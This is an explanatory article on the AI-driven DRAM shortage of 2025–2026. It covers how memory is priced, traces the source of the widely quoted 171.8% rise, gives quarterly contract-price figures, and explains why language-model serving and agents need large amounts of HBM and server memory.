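# The AI-driven memory chip shortage and the rise in DRAM prices

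## What are these memory chips, and how are they priced?

The memory chip shortage is a worldwide scarcity of the chips that hold data in computers, phones and servers. It began in the second half of 2025, when companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) started buying memory faster than manufacturers could make it, and it had not ended by December 2026. Prices have multiplied, and so has the revenue of the companies that make DRAM, the kind of memory at the centre of the shortage. They took in about $41 billion in the third quarter of 2025, based on revenues and market shares from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (2025), and more than $192.6 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), a trade-press summary of TrendForce's data.

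### DRAM and NAND flash

DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory, is a computer's working memory. It holds the programs and data that the processor is using. Each bit, a 1 or a 0, is stored in its own cell, normally a microscopic capacitor with a transistor as its switch. The capacitor is charged for one value and empty for the other. The charge leaks, so the computer has to rewrite every cell many times a second, usually at least once every 64 milliseconds. DRAM also loses its contents when the power goes off. Designers accept these drawbacks because such simple cells are small and cheap, and because the processor can reach any part of the memory very quickly.

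NAND flash is used for storage. Its cells trap charge inside the transistor itself and keep it there without power. It is slower than DRAM and costs much less per bit, partly because one cell can hold several bits. A laptop with "16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage" has 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 of NAND flash. Much of the world's NAND goes into solid-state drives (SSDs), which combine it with a controller chip and the software to run it, according to the annual report of the American memory maker Micron, *Form 10-K* (2025). An enterprise SSD is one made for data centres.

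Ordinary DRAM for PCs and servers follows a series of shared standards called DDR, for "double data rate", because it transfers data twice per clock cycle. DDR5 is the current generation and DDR4 the one before. They do not fit the same sockets, so the owner of a DDR4 computer cannot avoid high DDR4 prices just by buying DDR5. Phones use a low-power version called LPDDR, and graphics cards use one called GDDR. Servers use DDR4 or DDR5 on a different module, the RDIMM, which has an extra chip to steady the signals so that a server can hold far more memory than a PC. Since the memory chips in PCs and servers are much the same, laptop brands compete for the same output as cloud companies (the largest data centre operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta).

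High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM. Manufacturers stack up to 16 DRAM chips on a base chip, run connections vertically through the silicon, and place the stack right beside an AI processor. HBM's speed comes mostly from the number of connections. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, exchanges data over 2,048 lines at once, compared with 32 for a GDDR chip, and can move about two terabytes a second. HBM uses more silicon per bit than "conventional DRAM", the industry's term for all other DRAM.

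### Wafers, chips and bits

Every memory chip starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds hundreds of chips at once. Manufacturers then cut up the wafer, test the chips and package them. The packaged chips go either onto a module, often called a memory stick, or straight onto a circuit board.

The industry measures a chip's capacity in gigabits (Gb) and a module's in gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so a common 16 Gb DDR5 chip holds 2 GB, and eight of them make a 16 GB module. That chip appears on price lists as "2Gx8", meaning two billion addresses with eight bits at each. The 8 Gb DDR4 chip often used to represent the older standard is listed as "1Gx8".

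Analysts measure memory output in bits rather than wafers or chips. One chip may hold twice as much as another, and each new manufacturing process fits more bits on a wafer, which is how Micron and its rivals lower the cost per bit. A factory can therefore produce more memory without processing more wafers, or produce less by switching wafers to HBM. "Bit supply" is the total storage capacity that manufacturers produce, and revenue is the number of bits sold times the average price per bit.

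The research firm Counterpoint put the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.9 per gigabit, or a little over $15 per gigabyte, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). This is an average over all DRAM, including HBM, not the price of any particular product. Revenue was nearly five times its level of a year before, while bit shipments grew by only about 4% (whether over the quarter or the year is unclear). Counterpoint attributed the boom mainly to higher prices.

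### Contract, spot and retail prices

"The price of memory" can mean any of three prices, which can differ widely or even move in opposite directions at the same time.

The contract price is the price a memory maker and a large buyer negotiate for a set quantity over a set period. The sellers are Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and their smaller rivals, and the buyers are PC and phone brands, server manufacturers and cloud companies. Most parties fix the price for two weeks to a month, according to DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*, though the trade usually talks about these prices by the quarter. DRAMeXchange is TrendForce's price service and supplies most of the figures that newspapers quote.

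The spot price is the price of chips or modules for immediate delivery. Traders in the spot market include brokers, distributors and module makers, which are companies such as Adata that buy chips and sell finished memory sticks. The spot price changes throughout the day, and DRAMeXchange updates its main chip quotations three times daily. In a shortage, the spot price normally runs above the contract price because buyers without contracts have no other way to get chips. In a glut, it falls below the contract price as sellers clear surplus stock, even at a loss.

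The retail price is what a shopper pays for a finished memory module or drive. The shop sets it without negotiation, and it includes the module maker's costs and margin, the shop's margin and often sales tax. It also depends on when the shop bought its stock, so it can lag behind the chip market when prices rise or fall. TrendForce tracks retail SSD prices, or "street prices", twice a month.

Contract prices are confidential, so TrendForce estimates them. Its analysts survey buyers about what they paid and makers about what they charged, check the answers against each other and against the market, and publish only a high, a low and an average, according to DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*. They publish new figures for PC DRAM and server modules each month, and for phone DRAM and enterprise SSDs each quarter. These are informed estimates, but there is no public record of transactions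 to check them against.

Spot prices are a poor guide to what most buyers pay when few chips are traded, and TrendForce tells its readers to watch contract prices instead. TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* of 19 November 2025 reported that the spot price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip had risen 307% since the start of September, and that of an 8 Gb DDR4 chip 158%. It also described the spot market as "not the best indicator" of price trends, because buyers could not keep up with the increases and trading volumes were shrinking.

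The spot market is small even in normal times. DRAMeXchange puts it at 5–10% of DRAM output. That estimate is undated but must be old, because it assumes production of about 14 billion gigabits a month, or 42 billion a quarter. Revenue of $192.6 billion at $1.9 per gigabit implies roughly 100 billion gigabits in the third quarter of 2026. The spot market's share could well be lower today. *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, describes large buyers relying less on spot purchases and moving to long-term agreements, which run for several years.

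In July 2019, spot prices rose by 24% on average, while the contract price of a mainstream 8 GB DDR4 module fell 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) explained that memory makers were holding large stocks, which the spot market was too small to absorb. The spot rally therefore did not mean that the memory business was recovering. Spot prices react first and show which way prices are being pushed, but they are a poor guide to what buyers pay on average.

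Contract figures also have weaknesses. DRAMeXchange says its figures exclude special deals between a maker and a small group of strategic customers, and such customers matter a great deal in 2026. According to TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of the volume that buyers procure. TrendForce cites those ceilings as one reason contract prices are rising more slowly, so its averages seem to reflect at least some of these agreements, though it is hard to tell from outside how fully.

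Averages also differ in which chips they include. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. A headline about "DRAM contract prices" might refer to either figure.

### Quarter on quarter and year on year

The headlines of the two reports on the third quarter of 2026 give DRAM revenue growth as 24.5% and 369%. Both figures are sound, but the first compares the quarter with the one before it (quarter on quarter), while the second compares it with the same quarter of 2025 (year on year). That explains almost all of the gap, since the two firms' estimates differ only slightly.

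Successive price rises compound. Suppose a module's price has been steady at $100 for some time, then rises by 50% in one quarter, to $150, and by another 50% in the next. The second rise applies to $150, so it adds $75 and takes the price to $225. That is 125% more than a year earlier, rather than the 100% found by adding the two percentages.

If the price then stays at $225 for a full year, the quarterly change drops to zero at once, but the yearly change takes four quarters to get there. A reader who then sees "0% year on year" might think the trouble is over, although the module still costs two and a quarter times what it used to. Similarly, if increases are forecast to slow to 10–15% a quarter, prices are still expected to rise. Large percentage increases are also easy to misread. A rise of 307%, like that of the DDR5 chip in autumn 2025, means the new price is slightly more than four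 times the old one.

### Three makers, and a history of boom and bust

Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2025, SK hynix had 33.2% of DRAM revenue, Samsung 32.6% and Micron about a quarter, according to TrendForce. A year later, Samsung led with 37.8%, followed by SK hynix with 28.7% and Micron with 20.6%. Their combined share was then 87.1%, so the figure of over 90% often given in accounts of the shortage was right when the shortage began but had become too high.

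ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, has most of the remainder, with 9% in Counterpoint's figures. Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond make older types of DRAM and are filling gaps that the big three leave as they move to newer processes. These percentages are shares of revenue, so a company that sells more expensive products has a larger share than it would if output were measured in bits.

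Memory chip prices have been unstable even though there are so few suppliers and the industry's past includes a price-fixing case, which the US Department of Justice began to investigate in 2002. A memory factory costs much the same to run whether it is full or half empty, so makers have a strong reason to keep producing when demand weakens. Shared standards make one company's chips a close substitute for another's, so companies compete mainly on price. Because factories take years to build, new supply arrives late when demand jumps, sometimes just as the demand is fading.

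Prices have swung sharply for decades. In the mid-1980s, the price of what was then the standard chip fell from $3.50 to as little as 35 cents within 18 months. The price per bit rose by 45% in 1988 and by 47% in 2017, the largest jump in thirty years. In June 2025, shortly before the present shortage, Micron's *2025 Q3 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors, listed "significant volatility" in selling prices among the risks to its business. TechInsights thinks the spread of long-term agreements may make these swings smaller, but no downturn has tested those agreements yet.

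The last bust came in 2022 and 2023. People had bought PCs and other devices in large numbers during the pandemic and did not need new ones, so device makers with full warehouses cut their orders. Memory prices fell steeply, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut production to stop the fall. As the industry recovered, Micron's DRAM revenue rose from $10.98 billion in its financial year 2023 to $17.60 billion in 2024 and $28.58 billion in 2025. That last year ended on 28 August 2025, a few days before the run of spot price increases that TrendForce dates from the start of September.

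## How far have prices risen, and what does the 171.8% figure measure?

By August 2026, most DRAM cost between four and five times as much as a year earlier. Contract prices, South Korean export records and the industry's revenue all show an increase of roughly that size. The figure readers are most likely to have seen, a 171.8% rise in DRAM contract prices, is smaller and older. It compares the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2024, and most of the increase came later.

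### The history of the 171.8% figure

The Commercial Times, a Taiwanese business newspaper, reported the figure in early November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices skyrocket 171% year-over-year, outpacing the rate of gold price increases* repeated it in English, and Slashdot's *DRAM Costs Surge Past Gold as AI Demand Strains Supply* had summarised that article by 5 November. TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge by 171.8%* also credited the Commercial Times. TechSpot attributed the number to TrendForce instead, as did Ngo (2026) in *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold*, published on 8 January by the Vietnamese site VnExpress. They may be right, since the press usually gets contract prices from TrendForce, but neither article names a TrendForce report that contains the figure.

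Some reports that repeated the figure left out the quarter it referred to. VietNamNet wrote only that prices had surged by 171.8% "within just a year". Anyone who reads that in late 2026 will naturally assume it means the latest year and badly underestimate the increase. The TechSpot article cannot be about August 2026 either, because Ngo was already citing it in January.

None of these articles specifies which products the figure covers, but it is very unlikely to cover all DRAM. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Aug. 2025* (2025) put the rise in PC DRAM contract prices at only 8–13% for the third quarter of 2025. Nearly all of a 171.8% increase would therefore have had to happen in the previous three quarters, and memory prices were falling or flat for much of that time.

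Revenue figures also suggest that the average price of DRAM did not rise by 171.8%. DRAM makers took in about $41 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If their average price had been 2.7 times that of a year before, the same volume of memory would have earned them only about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Counterpoint's growth rates, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, put their revenue at about $27 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Revenue is unlikely to have risen from $15 billion to $27 billion over a winter of weak prices.

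The figure fits a single old product much better, the 8 Gb DDR4 chip that is DRAMeXchange's usual benchmark for PC memory. Its contract price fell 17% to $1.70 in September 2024, according to Wccftech's *DRAM & NAND Prices Witness Almost 20% Drop*. It had fallen about 2% the month before, according to TechRadar's *The price of RAM is falling fast*. The price was therefore about $2.10 in July, $2.05 in August and $1.70 in September, an average of $1.95.

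A year later, in July 2025, the chip cost $3.90, according to Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*. InternetUA's *Оперативна пам’ять стала майже у 5 разів дорожчою за рік* (2026) gives the price for August 2026 and the increase over the year, which imply a price of about $5.70 in August 2025. If the chip cost $6.30 in September 2025, the average for that quarter was $5.30, which is 171.8% above $1.95. If the price had stayed at its August level in September, the rise would have been about 162%.

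The 171.8% figure is probably this one chip's year-over-year price rise, averaged over the quarter. The match depends on an assumed price for September 2025, and another combination of products could conceivably give the same number. But this reading would explain such a large rise in a quarter when PC memory prices overall were up about 10%.

It would also mean that AI explains only part of the 171.8%. Calculating back from the monthly increases that Asia Business Daily lists gives a chip price of $1.35 in March 2025, which had nearly tripled by July. Manufacturers were moving from DDR4 to DDR5, so buyers who still needed DDR4 were competing for a shrinking supply. TrendForce said demand from cloud companies was drawing supply away from PC makers that summer, but it found that DDR5 prices rose only moderately while DDR4 prices rose substantially.

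The annual increase also depends on the month chosen. On the same series, the price was 86% higher than a year earlier in July 2025 and about 178% higher in August.

### The comparison with gold

Headlines in November 2025 reported that DRAM was outpacing gold, which was true of growth rates. Gold's average price in the third quarter of 2025 was about 40% higher than a year earlier, far short of the 171.8% figure for DRAM. But growth rates depend heavily on the starting point, and in the autumn of 2024 DRAM was in a slump while gold was already setting records.

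TrendForce's *South Korea’s DRAM Prices Reportedly Soar 12.5-Fold* (2026) summarises a later comparison, over a longer period, by the South Korean newspaper Chosun Biz. The newspaper found that the country's DRAM export price had risen 12.5-fold from its low three years and seven months earlier, while gold had risen 2.4-fold. This comparison also makes DRAM's rise look larger, because it starts near the bottom of the last bust.

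In August 2026, a kilogram of Korean DRAM was worth about as much as 620 grams of gold. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how valuable the chips have become, because a newer chip can hold twice as much data as an older one of similar weight.

### Prices in August 2026

The most important memory price for the cloud companies is that of server DRAM. Its contract price rose by 64% over the second half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar*, a research note of 25 August 2026. TrendForce expected a further rise of about 270% over 2026. Together, these increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive at the end of 2026 as in mid-2025 (1.64 × 3.70 ≈ 6.1).

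Part of that rise was still a forecast in August. For server DDR5, TrendForce gave increases of 53–58% for the second quarter of 2026, 13–18% for the third and 3–8% for the fourth. For the full-year increase to reach 270%, prices must have risen about 95% in the first quarter. On these figures, server memory that cost $100 in mid-2025 cost $164 at the end of that year. Its price then tripled to about $500 by mid-2026, rose to about $575 in the third quarter, and would reach a little over $600 by the end of the year.

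Deloitte's analysts similarly expected the cost of DRAM for AI servers to rise fourfold over 2026, according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026).

South Korea's trade statistics provide a check on TrendForce's survey-based estimates because they record what exporters shipped and its value. From 1 to 20 August 2026, the country exported DRAM chips, excluding finished modules, at an average of $92,183 per kilogram, about five times the price a year earlier (up 401.0%). The value of these exports rose by 504.8% to $9.807 billion. Dividing value by price gives about 106 tonnes of chips, about 21% more than in the same days of 2025.

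An export price per kilogram is an average across products, so it rises when exporters ship a larger share of expensive chips, even if no customer pays more for the same chip. It also rises when each chip holds more data. Chosun Biz says the standard chip has gone from 8 Gb to 16 Gb, but that this alone cannot explain an increase of this size.

The 8 Gb DDR4 chip avoids that problem because the product has not changed. Its contract price reached $25 in August 2026, about 4.4 times its price a year earlier.

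| Month | Contract price of an 8 Gb DDR4 chip |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | $1.70 |
| March 2025 | $1.35 (calculated) |
| July 2025 | $3.90 |
| August 2025 | about $5.70 (calculated) |
| January 2026 | $11.50 |
| March 2026 | about $13 |
| April 2026 | $16 |
| May 2026 | $20 |
| June 2026 | $21 |
| July 2026 | $24 |
| August 2026 | $25 |
| September 2026 | $26 |
| October 2026 | $27.50 |

The January price comes from 凤凰网's *10年来最贵DDR4！均价163元创历史新高* (2026), the March to August 2026 prices from InternetUA, and the last two from Rojas. In October, the chip's price rose for the nineteenth month in a row, to about twenty times its March 2025 level. The chip cost $2.90 when DRAMeXchange began tracking it in June 2016. Sozinov compares that price with the August 2026 price in *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*.

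News reports often mislabel this series. 凤凰网 calls the $24 of July 2026 a spot price, but it is a contract price from the same monthly series. InternetUA describes the 8 Gb chip as a module. An 8 GB module needs eight of these chips, which would have cost $200 at the August price, not including the costs of assembling, shipping and selling the module.

The benchmark is also an imperfect guide to the whole market. The big makers are phasing out DDR4, so its price partly reflects that scarcity, and few new data centres depend on it.

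### The increases quarter by quarter

Contract prices rose fastest between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. Buyers had expected an increase of about 30% for the fourth quarter of 2025, but by late October they were facing up to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, TrendForce had predicted in *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) that prices would keep rising, most steeply for older products. TechSpot put the increase for server modules at 40–50%. If that was the fourth-quarter rise, TrendForce's 64% for the half-year implies a rise of 9–17% in the third quarter. That would mean server DRAM prices had barely begun to rise in the quarter that the 171.8% describes.

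TrendForce also had to raise its forecast for conventional DRAM contract prices in the first quarter of 2026. It originally expected a rise of 55–60%, but on 2 February it raised that to 90–95% in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). PC sales had been stronger than expected at the end of 2025, and even the largest PC brands, which had guaranteed allocations, were running down their stocks. TrendForce now expected PC DRAM prices to more than double in a single quarter and server and phone DRAM prices to rise by around 90%, all of them records. Conventional DRAM prices actually rose by about 93–98%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

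The table gives TrendForce's figures for contract prices, each compared with the quarter before except in the top row.

| Period | Conventional DRAM | Server DRAM | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2025 | – | up 64% over the two quarters | Outcome |
| First quarter of 2026 | up 93–98% | up about 90% | Outcome for conventional; February forecast for server |
| Second quarter of 2026 | up about 60% | up 53–58% | As reported in August, after the quarter had ended |
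| Third quarter of 2026 | up 13–18% | up 13–18% | October estimate for conventional; August forecast for server |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | up 10–15% | up 3–8% | October forecast for conventional; August forecast for server |

The second-quarter figure for conventional DRAM comes from 凤凰网, which gives only the round number. The server figures for the last three quarters are for DDR5.

TrendForce's forecast for the third quarter held up better than its first forecast for the start of the year. At the beginning of July it predicted a rise of 13–18%, citing weaker demand for consumer devices and already high prices, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). Its estimate was the same at the start of October, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The exception was PC DRAM, for which TrendForce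 raised its forecast from 15–20% to 18–23%. On 18 November it was still predicting a rise of 10–15% for the fourth quarter, and smaller quarterly rises in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Including HBM lowered TrendForce's average price increase for the third quarter from 13–18% to 8–13%, but was expected to raise the fourth-quarter increase to 15–20%. Price growth would therefore slow at the end of 2026 for conventional DRAM but speed up for DRAM as a whole.

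Based on the midpoint of each range, conventional DRAM cost about 3.6 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the fourth quarter of 2025. With the increase forecast for the fourth quarter, it would end 2026 at about four times its price a year earlier.

The prices of some chips rose by more. The contract price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, about 5.5 times as much in eleven months, according to Fortune figures repeated by TechRadar. That period includes some of the increases of late 2025, and PC memory prices rose faster than those of other DRAM in early 2026. Retail prices of DDR5 modules also rose steeply.

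### Why some reports give 80%, 40% and 20%

Other articles describe much larger increases of about 80%, then 40%, then 20% in the last three quarters of 2026. These figures appear in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short item of 21 October. According to the text, TrendForce was citing other people's estimates from "several reports", although the headline credits the numbers to a research institution. TrendForce's name may have become attached to the estimates through its news service, which summarises articles from the Asian press and works independently of its research team. Three weeks earlier, its researchers had forecast 10–15% for conventional DRAM.

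Increases of 80%, 40% and 20% would triple the price in nine months, while TrendForce's own figures for conventional DRAM would roughly double it.

Both series could be accurate for different buyers. Li (2026), in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, reported on 7 July that suppliers had signalled increases of around 30% for the third quarter, and more for server modules, only days after TrendForce had forecast 13–18%. Suppliers usually open negotiations by asking for more than they get. A buyer without the price ceiling of a long-term agreement may also have paid 30% or 40% more while TrendForce's average rose by much less. This explanation is a fairly safe guess, but still a guess, because it is unclear from the October item which products or customers its numbers cover.

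Revenue is a rough test of which price series is closer to the average. DRAM revenue was $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $192.6 billion in the third, up 24.5% from the second. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $155 billion, some 59% more than in the first. That would fit TrendForce's price increase of about 60% if makers shipped about the same amount of memory in both quarters. If prices rose by 80%, shipments would have fallen by more than a tenth.

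A 40% price increase in the third quarter would again mean that shipments fell by about a tenth, while TrendForce's 13–18% would mean that they grew by 6–10%. Counterpoint reports that shipments grew by about 4%. If that figure is for the quarter, the average price rose by about 20%, somewhat above TrendForce's range but half of the 40%. The test is imperfect because revenue includes HBM, whose price moves differently, but 80% and 40% still look too high as averages for the whole market.

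Barclays data reported by TechRadar on 11 November showed contract prices up by 24% for DDR4 and 20% for DDR5 over the previous three months. DRAMeXchange's price for an 8 Gb DDR4 chip rose by about 15% between July and October.

### What the revenue figures imply about prices

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 allow a separate estimate of the yearly price increase. DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier, to 4.69 times its previous level. If bit shipments grew 4% over the same period, the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.04), an increase of roughly 350%.

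If the 4% refers to the quarter instead, shipments may have grown more over the whole year, and prices would then have risen less. But shipments would have had to grow by more than 17% in the year for the price multiple to fall below four.

TechRadar's headline puts the 369% next to the words "memory price", but the figure is growth in revenue. Shipments grew so little that revenue and prices rose by similar amounts. If shipments had doubled, the revenue figure would have greatly overstated the price rise.

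Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit implies a price of about 42 cents a year earlier. MS Hwang, a research director at the firm, wrote in late October that DRAM had once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and now cost about $2. Server modules, a fairly expensive DRAM product, peaked at about $1 per gigabit during the previous boom, in 2018. The average price for all DRAM is now nearly twice that.

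The benchmark chips cost more than this average. The 16 Gb DDR5 chip, at $48, costs $3 per gigabit. The 8 Gb DDR4 chip, at $27.50, costs about $3.44 per gigabit, so the older, slower standard is now more expensive. The published chip prices therefore seem a poor guide to what the largest customers pay per bit, although they show what a buyer with less bargaining power faces.

HBM does not explain the rise in the average, because its share of all DRAM revenue fell. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from conventional memory grew faster.

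The price increases have been large enough to change memory's share of the whole chip market. Memory of all kinds, including NAND flash, made up 28.9% of world semiconductor sales in 2025, or $230 billion. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, forecast that the share would reach 53.2% in 2026, or about $804 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Дефіцит пам’яті через ШІ*.

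## Why do AI data centres need so much memory?

Most of the extra demand for memory comes from companies that run large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT. Each AI chip needs fast memory for the model and for every conversation in progress. The server processors that work alongside it also need memory, and they need more now that models carry out long tasks on their own.

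### What sits in memory when a model answers

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. To produce text, a chip combines these weights with numbers that represent the text so far and calculates the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It repeats this for every token, so the operator keeps the whole model in memory. At two bytes per weight, a common size, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB, more than the DRAM in eight 16 GB laptops.

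The chip also has to store intermediate results for each conversation. In each of a model's many layers, the chip calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" and a "value". When it generates a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones to find which matter most, then blends their values accordingly. This step, called attention, lets a model connect a pronoun with a name many pages earlier.

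The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. Recalculating them for each new token would waste a great deal of work, so the software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 accounts for the key and the value that every token has. Heads are units within a layer that carry out attention separately and in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

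Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable model from 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the cache, or about 0.33 MB. An exchange of 1,000 tokens takes up about a third of a gigabyte. One user's 128,000-token conversation, roughly the length of a novel, takes up 42 GB, on top of the 140 GB for the model's weights.

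All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Ten users with conversations of that length would need 420 GB of cache, three times the size of the model.

Llama 3.1 70B keeps its cache smaller by having each group of eight attention heads share one set of keys and values. If each of its 64 heads had its own set, the cache for the long conversation would take up 335 GB instead of 42 GB. Developers have found further ways to compress the cache, but users have also moved to longer documents and tasks.

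Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces how much data the chip reads, but not how much it has to store, because the next token may need different weights. Training takes more memory than answering questions. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips store the corrections to each weight and a running record of past corrections as well as the weight itself. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 1.1 terabytes (TB) for this data alone.

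### Why the speed of memory matters

When a user submits a long document, the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. It reads each weight from memory and uses it thousands of times, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. But the chip has to write the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, it has to read all the weights and the conversation's cache from memory.

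Nvidia's B200, an AI chip released in 2024, can read about 8 TB a second from its HBM. At that rate, reading 140 GB of weights takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, so for a single user the chip would spend almost all its time waiting for data.

With the 42 GB cache included, the B200 could write at most 44 tokens a second for that user. A server processor with twelve channels of DDR5 reads about 0.6 TB a second, so it would manage only three tokens a second. AI chips use HBM mainly because DDR5 could not deliver the data fast enough, even though it could hold the same amount.

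Operators use the chip more efficiently by serving many users together. The chip reads the weights once to produce a token for every user, rather than rereading them for each one. The number of users it can serve this way depends on how many of their caches fit in memory.

Suppose each conversation is 8,000 tokens long and takes up 2.6 GB. A chip with 192 GB of HBM can hold the 70-billion-parameter model and 19 conversations, while a chip with 288 GB can hold the model and 56 conversations. The model's weights take up the same space on both chips, so 50% more memory allows nearly three times as many conversations. Real systems spread larger models over many chips and need some memory for other purposes, but the incentive to add HBM is the same.

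The table gives the maximum capacities that the chips' makers have published.

| AI chip | HBM per chip | Year of release or planned release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 2024 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 2024 |
| Google Ironwood | 192 GB | 2025 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2025 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 2026 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 2026 |
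| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 1 TB (as announced in March 2025) | 2027 |

The memory capacity of Nvidia's main AI chip has thus grown 3.6-fold in four years, while the number of chips sold has also risen steeply. The Rubin Ultra figure may be out of date. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives 384 GB for a next-generation Nvidia processor in 2027. Nvidia originally planned to put four processor chips in one package, so the lower figure could refer to a smaller version.

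### Agents and ordinary server memory

An agent is a language model that uses other software to work through a task in many steps. To fix a bug, for example, it might search the code, change a few lines, run the tests and try again. The AI chip generates the instructions, but the search and the tests run on ordinary server processors, which use ordinary server DRAM.

Each agent usually needs its own isolated workspace, so its mistakes cannot damage anything else. If a workspace uses 4 GB, a server with 1 TB of memory can hold about 250 of them. Agents also build up long caches, which sit idle while a test or search runs. Operators can move an idle cache from scarce HBM to server DRAM or flash storage and bring it back when the agent continues.

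AI systems already use more server processors per AI chip than they did a few years ago. Nvidia's standard H100 server had one processor for every four AI chips, while its GB200 system has one for every two. These figures don't include the servers that run agents' software.

TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (30 July 2026) put growth in server shipments at 17% for 2026 and forecast faster growth in 2027. It attributed the demand to cloud companies' spending, new processors from Intel and AMD, and the commercial use of agents. It did not estimate how much of that demand came from agents, and some of these servers will replace old ones.

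By October, TrendForce had linked AI agents directly to demand for RDIMM memory modules in general-purpose servers, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Cloud companies and server manufacturers were ordering more of these modules as processors became easier to get, which suggests that a lack of processors had been limiting memory demand. Memory makers had shifted some output to smaller RDIMMs at customers' request, but they still could not supply the mix buyers wanted. They lacked components and packaging and testing capacity, and could not easily change what their factories made.

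### Phone memory in AI servers

Nvidia also uses LPDDR, the kind of DRAM in phones, as the main memory for its own server processors. LPDDR uses less electricity than DDR5, which matters in a data centre with a limited power supply. According to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an analysis from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, each GB200 board, with one processor and two AI chips, has 480 GB of LPDDR5X. That is as much as 40 high-end phones with 12 GB each.

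Nvidia's next-generation processor, Vera, which is paired with the Rubin chip, can have far more LPDDR, up to 1.5 TB. A full rack with 36 Vera processors and 72 Rubin chips can hold 54 TB of LPDDR, enough for 4,500 phones with 12 GB each, and about 21 TB of HBM. The LPDDR comes on a new kind of removable module called SOCAMM, which TrendForce expects to add significantly to the memory in each server.

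Large data centre projects need a noticeable share of the world's DRAM output. In July 2026, South Korean and foreign companies agreed to work together on data centres with about 2 million AI chips (송, 2026, *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*). If all of them were Rubin chips in fully equipped racks, they would need about 4.6 billion gigabits of HBM and 12 billion gigabits of LPDDR. Together that is about a sixth of the DRAM the world produced in the third quarter of 2026, though the purchases would be spread over several years.

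Phone makers are affected by this competition even though they are making fewer phones. 蘇 reports that memory makers kept moving capacity from phone DRAM to servers and other more profitable products in late 2026, so supply to phone brands stayed tight. Supply of GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, is under similar pressure. AI chips account for most of the growth in demand for it, while memory makers prioritise products such as server DRAM on their advanced production lines.

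### How much of the world's memory goes to data centres?

TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules will make up 51% of the DRAM bits produced in 2026. CSIS cites a range of 50–70% for data centres' share of all memory chips, and another of its articles, *AI Has a Memory Problem*, puts their share at roughly 70% of world memory output.

The estimates may differ largely because they count different things. TrendForce measures DRAM bits, while "memory chips" normally includes NAND flash. Neither CSIS article says whether its percentages refer to bits, wafers or sales.

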